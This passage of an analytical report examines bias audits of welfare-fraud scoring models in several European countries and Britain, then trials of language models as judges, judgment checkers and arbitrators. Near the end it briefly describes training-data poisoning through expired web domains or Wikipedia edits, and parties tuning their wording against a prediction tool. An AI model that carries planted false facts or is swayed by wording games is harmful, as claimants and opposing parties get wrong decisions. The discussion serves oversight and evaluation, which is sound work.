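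Even if a person decides every claim, as the officials say, that person may rely on what the software found. Suppose a veteran files a claim for hearing loss, and the software fails to retrieve the one test that links it to his service. The claims processor correctly finds no such link in the file and denies the claim. A quality reviewer who reads the same incomplete file will agree with her, and the VA will record the denial as accurate.

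The VA could catch this kind of error by drawing a random sample of claims its software had prepared and having reviewers search the original records without seeing what the software found. The reviewers should do the same for claims employees had prepared by hand, because people overlook documents too. With 1,825 claims in each group and error rates near 5%, the VA could detect a difference of about 1.4 percentage points between the two groups' error rates.

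## Outside audits for bias in the scoring of benefit claimants

A random quality review can show how often an agency is wrong, but its sample usually includes too few people from any one group to show which groups the errors affect most. This gap matters when software chooses whom to investigate. Several European benefit agencies have scored claimants statistically on how likely their claims are to be wrong, then sent those with the highest scores to an investigator. Journalists, campaigners and supervisory bodies have tried to find out whether these scores single out some groups without good reason.

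What outside auditors can learn depends on what the agency gives them. Outcome data list the people the agency investigated and what it found. With these data alone, an auditor can count correct and mistaken flags in each group, but she can't tell what caused any difference between groups. With the model alone, she can invent claimants, change one detail at a time and see how the score changes. This shows her what raises a score, but not whether people with high scores really had more wrong with their claims. With both, she can measure a bias, trace it to its cause and test a fix.

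Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, has examined outcomes in Sweden, a model in Rotterdam, and both in Amsterdam. Such access is rare. Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. It contacted dozens of cities, but only Rotterdam released everything needed to run its model. Cities that release this information may be more careful than others, so these audits may not represent a typical agency.

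### Three measures that can disagree

Suppose a score covers two groups of 1,000 claimants each. In group A, 100 people have faulty claims, and in group B, 300 do. The rest are called "honest" here, though many of the faulty claims may be innocent mistakes. The score flags half of the faulty claims in each group, and half of its flags are wrong.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 10% (100 of 1,000) | 30% (300 of 1,000) |
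| Share of flagged people who did nothing wrong | 50% (50 of 100) | 50% (150 of 300) |
| Share of honest people flagged | 5.6% (50 of 900) | 21.4% (150 of 700) |

Although a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, an honest member of group B is nearly four times as likely as an honest member of group A to face an investigation.

Better programming can't remove this conflict. If F is a group's flag rate, W the share of its flagged members who did nothing wrong, and H the share of the whole group who are honest, then the share of honest people flagged is

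F × W / H.

When F and W are equal in both groups but H differs, the result must also differ, unless the score never flags an honest person, so someone has to choose which inequality to accept. Lighthouse Reports observes that governments often prefer the second measure, how reliable a flag is, while civil rights groups look at who bears the investigations. The third measure is closest to what an honest claimant would want to know, but calculating it requires an estimate of H, and only a random sample gives a trustworthy one.

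### Rotterdam's model without the outcomes

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* explains how Braun, Constantaras and colleagues examined the model. The city gave them the model and its code but refused to release the training data. It then sent them charts in a web file whose code still contained the underlying records, without names or the labels showing who had committed fraud.

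The researchers made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. Any difference in scores therefore came from gender alone. They also compared the scores of the real men and women, who differ in age, language and other ways. The two tests can produce quite different results. Real parents appeared in the high-risk group 1.7 times as often as expected from their share of the data, but when the researchers changed the data so that everyone had one child, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from characteristics that often accompany parenthood, such as a past relationship.

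Being young raised scores more than any other characteristic. People with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be put in the high-risk group as the same people with good Dutch, and women were 1.25 times as likely as men. Among the real recipients, those with money troubles were more than twice as likely to be put in that group as those without. The effects also accumulated, and the model flagged more than five times as many people when the researchers changed everyone's data to describe a migrant mother as when they changed it to describe a single Dutch man.

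Without the labels, the audit can't show whether any of these groups broke the rules more often, but it can show that the model was weak. In the city's own evaluation, it did only 50% better than picking people at random, and random checks found irregularities in about 21% of cases. If that 50% refers to the share of checks that found irregularities, the model's share was about 32%, and about two out of three people it flagged had done nothing wrong.

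Rotterdam accepted the findings. It told the researchers that it had changed the variables four times before withdrawing the model in 2021, and that it now considered the language variables an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. WIRED reported that the city suspended the model after criticism from government-backed auditors. The city said it was designing a replacement but would not share the details.

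### France's family benefits fund

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf), France's family benefits fund, calculates more than 13 million scores a month from data on over 32 million people. Low income, unemployment, and receiving the minimum income benefit or disability benefits all raise a score, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (La Quadrature du Net, 2026). La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group, published an analysis of the model in November 2023. Couturier, a member of parliament, raised the analysis with the responsible minister in *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*.

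Outsiders had code from France but no data on outcomes. Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), the minutes of a working group of the fund's ethics committee, provides some of the missing figures. Long-running overpayments appear in 31% of single parents' files, compared with 18% of all files. Single parents account for 27% of the long and large overpayments, but they made up 49% of the top 1% of scores in the model introduced in 2018.

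Those rates imply that roughly one claimant household in six has a single parent. The fund carried out about 160,000 checks based on the scores in 2024. If half of them were on single parents, that was about 80,000 checks, compared with around 26,000 if households had been selected at random.

Accurate scores could still have this effect. A group with a moderately higher risk can dominate the top of a ranking, just as a population that is slightly taller on average supplies most of the very tall people. The fund can reduce the imbalance by checking more people. The working group expected the single parents' share to fall to between 40 and 43% if the fund checked the top 5% instead of the top 1%.

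Staff also affect who gets checked. They left 37% of the files scoring 0.9 or more unchecked for at least a year, so an audit of scores does not fully show who gets investigated.

In its defense, the fund says it left out sensitive variables such as gender and nationality from the start. It argues that it can't avoid using income because many benefits depend on it. The fund says it uses the model to look for overpayments rather than underpayments because claimants or local offices eventually correct 90% of underpayments but only 40% of overpayments (Cnaf, 2025). The working group found no direct discrimination against single parents in the one variable it examined, which concerns a couple's employment. It asked for the same analysis of nationality and disability.

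Fifteen organizations challenged the algorithm before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024, and ten more joined in January 2026. La Quadrature du Net reports that the national ombudsperson told the court the algorithm discriminates. Cnaf began using a new model in January 2026 and published its code. Five days later, it was still trying to keep the code at issue in the case secret, as La Quadrature du Net (2026) complained to the court. Cnaf presents the new model as ethical by design, but the published code shows only how the model calculates a score and doesn't reveal who ends up under investigation.

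### Sweden's outcomes without the model

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, used a machine-learning model to select for investigation parents who had claimed pay for staying home with a sick child. The agency rejected requests for information about its models for three years. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* explains that the reporters instead got data from a supervisory body that had examined the model in 2018. The data covered 6,129 investigations from 2017, including 5,082 cases selected by the model and 1,047 selected at random. The random cases made it possible to estimate how many people in each group had made mistakes, which nobody could do in Rotterdam.

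The model was 1.5 times as likely to select women as men, and about 2.5 times as likely to select people with a foreign background as people with a Swedish one. The ratio was about three for people without a degree and for people with below-median incomes. Honest members of these groups were also investigated needlessly more often, by factors of 1.7 for women, 2.4 for people with a foreign background and more than three for the other two groups. The absolute risk was low because the model selected only about one applicant in 190.

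The measures conflict for people with a foreign background, as they do for group B in the table. Flags on people with a foreign background were correct 1.2 times as often as flags on people with a Swedish background, so the agency could argue that the model was, if anything, too lenient towards them. The agency can't make that argument about women, because flags on women were correct slightly less often than flags on men.

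The random sample showed no sign that women made more mistakes than men, though with about 590 women and 460 men it could have missed a difference of a few percentage points. *Excess use of Temporary Parental Benefit* (2007) describes a 2006 randomized experiment designed to uncover hidden overuse of the same benefit. The experiment classed 19% of women's use and 28% of men's as excessive, which makes it less likely that women made more mistakes that the sample missed.

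Försäkringskassan did not dispute the analysis. It replied that being wrongly selected is no disadvantage, because a human investigator makes the final decision, and that the model was more accurate than random selection. The reporters also applied the agency's own fairness test to the 2017 data. A group fails the first step if its share of the model's selections is more than double or less than half its share of a random sample, or differs by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so women could have made up 78% of the model's selections and the model would still have passed. Only people with higher education failed this step, because their share had halved, and the second step cleared them.

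Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025, citing the journalists' article in its letter (*Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*). The welfare agency replied in September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier. IMY closed the case in November because there was nothing left to examine, so it never ruled on whether the model had been lawful (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). The agency told Computer Weekly that it had withdrawn the model to assess it against the EU's AI rules and had no plans to bring it back, since employers now send it absence data (*Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*).

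Försäkringskassan still selects people by risk. Since October 2025 it has used fixed rules to choose which recipients of sickness benefit to check against tax records, and the government has asked whether it should build more such profiles. The agency's *Redovisning av plan för genomförande av uppdrag att förebygga felaktiga utbetalningar* (2026) describes plans to evaluate the accuracy and cost of the new check but doesn't mention comparing groups.

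### Britain's audit of itself

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which support people until their first regular payment. Outsiders do not have access to the model or the case data, so the main evidence is the department's own analysis. Its February 2024 assessment, released after a freedom-of-information request, showed statistically significant disparities in referrals and outcomes for every protected characteristic it covered, including age, disability, marital status and nationality.

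Statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of a disparity here. The model scores about a million requests a year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*. If two groups each had half a million people, the difference between referral rates of 3.0% and 3.1% would be statistically significant. The public needs the rates to judge whether a disparity is serious.

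The department published a fuller assessment in July 2025. In it, the department acknowledged that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, as Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reported, and compared this with how often staff then rejected the advance. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* also weighs the disparities against the scale of fraud and the safeguards. Comparing rejection rates is informative only if staff treat both groups alike. If staff are quicker to disbelieve non-UK nationals, a high rejection rate for that group will make a biased model look accurate.

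DWP partly addresses this by mixing control-group cases in with the high-risk ones and not telling the employee handling a case its risk rating or whether the model chose it. Staff therefore can't simply defer to the score, though they may still have their own prejudices.

The department has not published which factors raise a score. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects EU citizens' rights in the UK, looked at classified material and reported in August 2026 that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor, though IMA (2026) gives no details. Leaving nationality out doesn't prevent a disparity between nationalities, and the department had already measured one.

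The scale of the fraud is uncertain as well. According to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026), the department estimated fraud in advances at £20 million to £85 million in 2021/22 and zero to £60 million in 2024/25, and it has no formal program of random checks to narrow the range. Those ranges overlap so much that fraud may not have fallen. The department shows no sign of withdrawing the model. In July 2026 it sent Parliament an assessment of the model's effectiveness (DWP, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

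### Amsterdam's attempt to remove the bias

Amsterdam is a hard case for both critics and defenders of these models, because the city tried to build a fair one and let outsiders observe the process. Its model, Smart Check, scored new welfare applications on whether they deserved investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and reject a higher share of those it investigated, and it wanted the model to be less biased than its caseworkers. Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, none of which was gender or ethnic background.

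Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the audit. The city released code and documents, but privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and returned totals for eight demographic characteristics. The reporters therefore had to place some trust in the city. It could not exactly reproduce all of its own earlier results, though the reporters saw no sign of tampering.

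The first version of Smart Check was biased against non-Dutch applicants by two measures and against Dutch applicants by a third. It flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, it flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. But 40% of its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants.

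The city chose a fourth measure, the share of each whole group that was wrongly flagged, which is F × W in the earlier formula. It was 13.7% for Dutch applicants and 17.7% for the others. The city reasoned that equalizing this share would spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The choice is humane, but it doesn't protect honest people equally. The reported figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the others had nothing wrong with their applications. If the city had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group, an honest Dutch applicant would have had a 28% chance of being flagged and an honest non-Dutch applicant a 37% chance.

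To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. As a simplified example, suppose that 60 of 100 past applicants with a non-Western nationality had the label "investigation worthy". If each of those 60 counts as five-sixths of a case and each of the other 40 as one and a quarter, both groups add up to 50. Among applicants with Western nationalities, labelled cases count for more and the others for less until they also balance, which removes the link between nationality and the label. People with non-Western nationalities had been almost twice as likely as others to be wrongly flagged, and on past applications the change nearly closed that gap. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, because the city had corrected for nationality only.

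From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened all incoming applications in a pilot with real consequences for applicants. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more likely than men. Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Some of it may be chance, since a pilot this short doesn't yield many cases. If it had covered 300 women and 300 men, for example, wrongly flagging 24% of the women and 20% of the men would not have been good evidence of a real difference.

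More than half of the training cases carried the label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of recipients. A cut-off that suited the training data was therefore probably too low for ordinary applicants. In the pilot, the city investigated more people than before, with about the same chance of finding something. It could have raised the cut-off, but it is unclear whether that would have removed the bias. The city shelved Smart Check in late November 2023. That would have been the right decision even without the bias, because the model had met neither of its other two goals.

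### How bias gets into a score

Bias can enter a model most simply through the agency's choice of whom to investigate in the past. Rotterdam's training data mixed random checks with anonymous tips and "theme" investigations, which could cover all young men on welfare in one neighborhood. Suppose men and women break the rules equally often, but the agency chose most of the women it investigated through tips, which were right 40% of the time, and most of the men through theme investigations, which were right 20% of the time. A model trained on these cases will rate women as twice the risk, even though no caseworker treated a woman unfairly. Amsterdam admitted that the labels used to train its Smart Check model were also open to interpretation.

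An agency's definition of wrongdoing can distort a score or the case for using one. When Försäkringskassan estimated fraud in its sick-child benefit, it treated the errors in every application with two or more wrongly paid days as intentional, without investigating intent. Under that rule, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes counted as fraud. With a cut-off of four days, the share would have been about 6%.

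Bias can also enter through proxies. Rotterdam's model had no variable for ethnicity but about 20 for language, including one that recorded which of 265 languages a person spoke. Deleting such variables may not be enough, because others carry some of the same information. Caseworkers tended to predict a longer job search for people who had not passed the Dutch-language requirement, and the model used those predictions too. To check for proxies, an agency has to know the characteristic it is trying to ignore. France's fund can't tell whether its scores burden foreigners unless it compares the scores by nationality.

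Missing data can do as much damage as biased data. People under 27 made up about 7% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients but only 0.4% of the training data (52 people), yet age was the model's most important variable. The model learned to give young people higher risk scores from those few cases. Many recipients had the language code "0", which the city could not explain, and they too were overrepresented among the high scores. Caseworkers also wrote fewer comments about people with poor Dutch, and the blank fields slightly raised the score of the migrant profile that Braun and colleagues tested.

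### Are caseworkers any fairer?

Defenders of scoring can fairly point out that caseworkers who choose whom to investigate have prejudices too, and that these can't be extracted from a file and tested 13,000 times, as a scoring model can. Riksrevisionen, the Swedish national audit office, found indications of ethnic discrimination in several agencies' decisions on support, checks and interventions (*Etnisk diskriminering*, 2026). The Swedish government replied that uncertainty about which methods agencies may use to look for such discrimination was holding back their work.

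In France, police can also prompt investigations of claimants, which may be worse than selection by the algorithm. They can ask the benefits fund to check someone on mere suspicion, and they do so several thousand times a year, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026). The group alleges that these requests target young people from ethnic minorities and residents of poor districts, and it challenged the practice in court in November 2026. This allegation comes from a plaintiff and lacks a count of requests by demographic group, but police do not have to justify their requests, which makes abuse easy.

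Few audits directly compare a model with the caseworkers it would replace, and the best comparison comes from Amsterdam. The city's caseworkers had different biases from its model, Smart Check. They wrongly investigated women more often than men and, if anything, non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones. The first version of the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. After reweighting, it looked fairer than they did on nearly every sensitive characteristic, and the City of Amsterdam announced in its public register that the model was also better at judging which applications deserved investigation. The pilot did not confirm this. Because the model replaced the caseworkers during the pilot, the city couldn't compare their fairness on the same applications. It would have been better to have each screen a random half of the applications.

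Human selection can be biased, but that doesn't show that a score will be less biased. Agencies could instead select people at random, which gives everyone the same chance of a check and so equalizes both the flag rate and the share of honest people flagged across groups. An amendment in France's Assemblée nationale proposed random selection for all checks where no facts point to fraud. Random checks find fewer irregularities, however. On the Rotterdam figures, 1,000 random checks would find about 210, while 1,000 checks chosen by the model would find about 315. Whether the extra 105 justify concentrating investigations on young people and migrants is a political question that a city council could debate using these figures.

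### After the flag

All of these measures are based on who was flagged or what the investigator decided, so they count every needless investigation equally, however intrusive it was. One person may send in a bank statement and hear nothing more. In Rotterdam, investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes, and some people lost all their benefits over small errors. A former investigator told La Quadrature du Net that French staff may note the license plates outside a woman's house and ask the police who owns the cars, to find out whether she lives alone.

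Auditors could therefore test Försäkringskassan's claim that a wrong flag does no harm, but not with flag rates. Investigators would need to record how long payments stopped, what they asked claimants for, and what happened to people who couldn't supply it. *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), a report by the French ombudsperson, the Défenseur des droits, examines this stage. It finds that claimants' defenses have limited influence on the committees that decide on fraud and penalties, and that overlapping monthly repayments can leave people without enough to live on.

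Harm to claimants after they are flagged can also distort the audit. Suppose a score wrongly flags 100 native speakers and 100 people who struggle with the language, and each gets a letter demanding documents within two weeks. Five of the native speakers and 25 of the others misunderstand the letter and lose their benefits for failing to cooperate. If the agency records those cases as confirmed irregularities, an auditor will count 95 wrong flags in the first group and only 75 in the second, and may conclude that the score is more reliable for people who struggle with the language. To catch this, the auditor would have to sample the "confirmed" cases and have someone who speaks the claimant's language phone to find out what happened.

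## Trials of language models as deciders of disputes

The scores in the European audits only selected people for a check, but a language model can read both sides' accounts, choose a winner and write the ruling. Researchers have tried this mainly on court cases, professional exams and commercial disputes. These differ from benefit claims but raise the same problem of how to tell a good decider from a bad one.

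Software that refused unemployment benefits to everyone who quit a job would give the same answer however a claimant worded her story and whatever irrelevant but sad details she included. If adjudicators had refused 85% of such claims in the past, it would also agree with them 85% of the time. It would still wrongly refuse a care worker who quit because her night shifts were dangerous. A model can therefore be consistent, ignore irrelevant facts and usually agree with past decisions while getting the law wrong.

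### Strict application of the rules

In April 2026, the legal scholar Eric Posner described experiments that compared AI models with human judges. One involved choice of law, the rules that determine which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without a mistake. This is good evidence that models can apply complicated rules correctly. Parts of a benefit claim are similar, such as checking earnings against a formula. But no formula determines how dangerous a shift must be to give the care worker good cause to quit.

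In an earlier experiment, reported in *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had already decided. The appeal had four versions, differing in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings, but sympathy did not. The judges had shown the opposite pattern, while law students had responded much as the model did. Posner and Saran tried changing GPT-4o's instructions to make it act more like a judge, but this did not work. The model is now several generations old, but Posner reported the same strictness in the later experiments.

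Whether strictness helps claimants depends on the law. In Australia, a decider that applied the statute strictly would have rejected income averaging in every Robodebt case, as the tribunal member Terry Carney did in the cases he heard. In the Netherlands, a strict decider could have applied the all-or-nothing repayment rule just as harshly to every family.

Posner is also wary of using language models as judges. He asked whether anyone would want law students as judges, since they, like the models, apply rules rigidly. He also doubts that the reasons a model gives are what produced its answer. If he is right, those reasons could mislead a claimant who wants to appeal. A claimant told that she lost because she never warned her manager about the danger will look for proof that she did, when the result may have depended on something else.

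Sympathy is only one irrelevant factor that might sway a model, and the war crimes experiment doesn't show whether a model would treat a claimant differently because of a foreign name or clumsy English. An agency could test for this as the auditors of Rotterdam's model did, by changing one detail in a file and running it through the model again.

### Rewording and rerunning a case

A federal appeals judge asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The answer did not affect the outcome of that case, but a question like this can decide whether an insurer pays. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, 2025) tested models on legal interpretation and found that changing the format of a question could lead to a completely different conclusion. The models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's judgments. A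 speaker quoted in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* concluded that language models can't stand in for an ordinary reader of a legal text, because their design involves random and arbitrary choices.

These findings are compatible with Posner's, because choice-of-law rules can lead step by step to an answer, but no rule settles whether a trampoline is landscaping. Most claims involve both kinds of question, so an agency should test the model on both. It could run 500 closed claims through the model ten times each, changing the order of the two sides' accounts or rewording the facts. If the outcome changed in 15 of the 500 claims, or 3%, an agency with 200,000 similar claims a year could expect wording or order to affect the outcome of about 6,000 of them, which a person should decide instead.

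A model can easily be more consistent than human deciders, since disability judges differ widely in their decisions. But if a model replaced those judges and misread one rule, every claimant affected by the error would lose, including those whose judge would have applied the rule correctly.

### Agreement with past decisions

The easiest way to test a model is to give it old cases and count how often it reaches the recorded result. In Kluwer Mediation Blog's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes* (2025), a mediator reports giving a model the documents from 12 anonymized disputes and getting a figure within 10% of the real settlement each time. However, the mediator had first refined the prompts, apparently on the same disputes, and was developing a service of this kind. Even without those problems, 12 successes in 12 disputes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22%. A settlement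 also reflects how long each side could afford to fight, so a model that predicts the settlement may not have found the fair amount.

*DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models as assistants in car insurance and domain-name disputes. Without any training on past disputes, the models had to name the stronger party, accept or reject each demand, and rate each argument as strong or weak. The researchers compared the answers with how each dispute had ended.

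One test case shows the limits of scoring a model by whether it agrees with the final human decision. A truck owner in India took out insurance on December 19, 2002, and said that thieves had taken the truck on December 23. The insurer replied that the theft had happened on December 18, a day before the policy began. A district commission sent the owner to the civil courts, but a state commission then ordered the insurer to pay. The national commission agreed with the state commission because it saw no reason to doubt the police report. A model that sides with the owner is marked correct only because the last of these three bodies did the same.

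Agreement is an even weaker measure of accuracy when past decisions were often wrong. If an agency got 20% of its past claims wrong, a model that applied the law perfectly would agree with its adjudicators on only 80% of claims. On agreement, it would rank below a model that copied all their decisions and was right on only 80%. A model with 85% agreement could be right on anywhere from 65% to 95% of claims, depending on whether it disagreed with the adjudicators where they were right or where they were wrong.

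High agreement is also easy to reach when most cases have the same outcome. A model that answered "overturn" to every appealed nursing denial in the inspector general's data would have agreed with the insurers 95% of the time without reading the files.

To measure legal correctness, several experts would have to decide the test cases again without knowing the original result. The test cases should include ones where the model's result matches the original, because both may be wrong.

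### An exam with human examiners

Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2025 test in which GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, took the chamber's qualifying exam under the same conditions as human candidates. The models scored satisfactorily on 50 multiple-choice questions about the law, but none passed the second part, a written judgment on a case study. Their weaknesses included invented material, wrong citations and poor arguments.

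The exam used the official committee's marks as its standard, which is much better than agreement with old rulings. But a single case study is a small test, and developers have since replaced all three models with far stronger ones. The result shows what models could do in 2025 and does not give reason to think that current ones would fail.

The finding about grading may last longer. The researchers also had language models mark the answers, but their marks often differed from the committee's. The models had done fairly well in practice runs on material from five earlier exams, so those runs gave no warning. A vendor that has one model grade another's draft denials could likewise get good results that a human examiner would not endorse.

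### Models as checkers of judgments

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AR-BENCH*, tested models on reviewing decisions instead of making them. They took real criminal judgments from China and planted errors in some of them by changing the charge, leaving out a second charge, or setting a prison term or fine outside the legal limits. The test material contains 8,700 judgments. Fourteen models had to decide whether a judgment contained an error, name the type of error and correct it. The table gives the share of correct answers for four of the models.

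| Model | Detecting an error | Naming its type | Correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 92% | 94% | 73% |
| Qwen3-Max | 92% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% | 89% | 51% |
| LawLLM-7B | 26% | 40% | 31% |

The best models were much better at detecting errors than at correcting them, so they would be more useful for alerting a human reviewer than for issuing a new decision. LawLLM-7B, a small model trained for law, performed worst, so buyers can't assume that a model labelled as legal is good.

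As with fraud checks, a checker with a good detection score can still raise many false alarms. GPT-5.1 averaged about 86% accuracy across sound and faulty judgments. If 500 of an agency's 10,000 decisions were wrong, a checker with that accuracy on both sound and faulty decisions would catch 430 errors but also flag 1,330 correct decisions, so about three in four of its flags would be false.

Li and colleagues also compared Qwen3-Max with people on 150 judgments and concluded that the people were substantially better. The people scored 70 out of 100 on correcting errors, and the model scored 54. Both scored just under 50 on detecting errors, using a measure that averages results for sound and faulty judgments, most likely because all 150 judgments contained an error. If so, the people caught about 98% of the errors and the model about 94%, but the comparison does not measure how often either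 objects to a sound judgment.

The errors were easiest to find when the reasoning was still sound. Qwen3-Max was right 97% of the time when an altered result followed the court's original reasoning, and 95% when the researchers had also altered the reasoning. A checker can notice that a result doesn't match the reasons given for it, but it loses that clue when a decider makes a mistake early and then argues consistently from it.

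### When decider and checker make the same mistake

People planted the errors in *AR-BENCH*, so the models were not especially likely to make the same ones. But if an agency uses the same model to decide claims and to check those decisions, a model that misreads the rule on leaving a job for medical reasons will probably misread it again when it reviews the refusal.

Suppose the deciding model gets 5,000 of 100,000 claims wrong, and the checker catches 80% of errors unrelated to its own. If all 5,000 errors are unrelated, 1,000 get through. But if 3,000 of them come from misreadings that both share, and the checker catches only 10% of those, it finds 300 of the shared errors and 1,600 of the other 2,000, so 3,100 wrong decisions get through.

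The agency might not notice. If it had measured the 80% catch rate with planted errors, it would divide the 1,900 errors found by 0.8 and estimate a total of 2,375. It would conclude that only 475 people had received a wrong decision, when the true number was more than six times as high.

A checking model from another company should help, but its errors may not be independent of the first model's. Both may have learned from the same legal texts, and the agency may give both the same faulty manual. Karp and colleagues also cite research in which model graders were biased toward model-written text.

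To measure the overlap, the agency needs people to review a random sample of decisions against the law itself. It can then count the errors that both the reviewers and the checker found. In this example, a sample of 2,000 decisions would contain about 100 errors, and the checker would have flagged about 38 of them, not 80.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decider settle their dispute instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association, a large nonprofit provider, launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025. The tool handles only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without witnesses (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as the first tool from a major arbitration institution to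 generate awards (arbitrators' rulings). The association trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards and refined it with expert-labeled examples. It runs on OpenAI's models, according to Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, which quotes The Verge.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page sets out the steps:

1. The parties submit their positions, evidence and legal authorities. The tool summarizes them, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
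2. The tool writes an overview of the case with a timeline and the main issues, on which the parties can comment.
3. It summarizes and analyzes the key issues for a human arbitrator, who can edit the summaries and give feedback on the analyses.
4. It drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises as needed and issues.

Asking the parties to confirm the facts is a strength. If the tool overlooks an email in which a homeowner approved $30,000 of extra work, the builder can point it out before anyone decides the case. But the parties never see the tool's analysis of the issues or its draft award, so if the tool has the right email but misreads the contract clause on extra work, only the arbitrator can catch the mistake.

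Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the parties consent to have the AI "make a preliminary decision in the case", which a human arbitrator reviews, validates and finalizes. The association insists that only the arbitrator decides the case. Both descriptions are accurate if the arbitrator weighs the evidence independently, but if she only checks that the draft reads well, the AI effectively decides the case.

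A supporter writing in the American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) expects arbitrators to be extra vigilant because they know they are part of an important experiment. That may be true of the first few dozen cases, but the novelty will wear off. The writer also admits not knowing whether AI can yet decide any type of arbitration dispute.

There may be very few cases to learn from. As of March 2026, the AI Arbitrator had produced no awards, partly because both sides must agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, found many lawyers reluctant to be the first to use it. A party that expects to lose also has little reason to agree to a faster process once the dispute has begun.

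The association nonetheless advertises that cases finish 20 to 25% faster and cost 35 to 45% less. In February it estimated that case time could fall by 40 to 50%, from 60–75 days to 30–45, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). There had been no award by March, so the February estimate can't have come from completed cases.

None of these figures measures accuracy. The association could publish how often arbitrators change the outcome in the tool's draft, though a low number could mean either good drafts or careless review. A better test would be to have arbitrators decide 300 closed disputes again, none of them used in training, without seeing the draft or the original award, and compare the results. Good results on small construction cases still wouldn't show that the tool is ready for consumer and employment disputes,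 which the association expects to extend it to. In those disputes, one side is often a person without a lawyer, who may be less able to spot what a summary leaves out.

Few outsiders would learn of a wrong award, because arbitration is confidential. US courts also generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning, so there is unlikely to be an overturn rate to study. An arbitrator's private use of a chatbot is even harder to detect. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a losing party accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute, but a federal court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. According to Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, a Canadian decision set aside an award for overreliance on AI. The article also raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no glaring errors.

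### Invented citations and planted facts

A model can also make mistakes because of what the parties submit. Courts increasingly receive filings that cite nonexistent cases, usually because a lawyer trusted a chatbot, and some courts have punished the lawyers. The confirmation step in the AI Arbitrator would not necessarily catch this, because a party who cites an invented ruling will still confirm an accurate summary of it. Someone has to look up the ruling, which the opponent's lawyer may do in a lawsuit, but many benefit claims have no opponent.

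The association also sells a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same technology to predict a decision from one side's submission before the case begins. A party can use it to find the weak points in its argument. The party could also test several versions of the argument and file the one the tool predicts will win, which would work best if the tool is as sensitive to wording as the models Purushothama tested.

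A model could also be manipulated before it is given a case. The speaker quoted by Harvard Law School cited work by Google researchers in which an attacker could plant a false fact in a model's training data by spending as little as $60 on expired web domains, or by editing obscure Wikipedia entries. This would be a clumsy way to win one claim, since the attacker would have to act before the developer collected the data. It makes more sense for someone with an interest in thousands of similar disputes. A checker built on the same model would have learned the same false fact.

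## Experiments with human reviewers of AI recommendations

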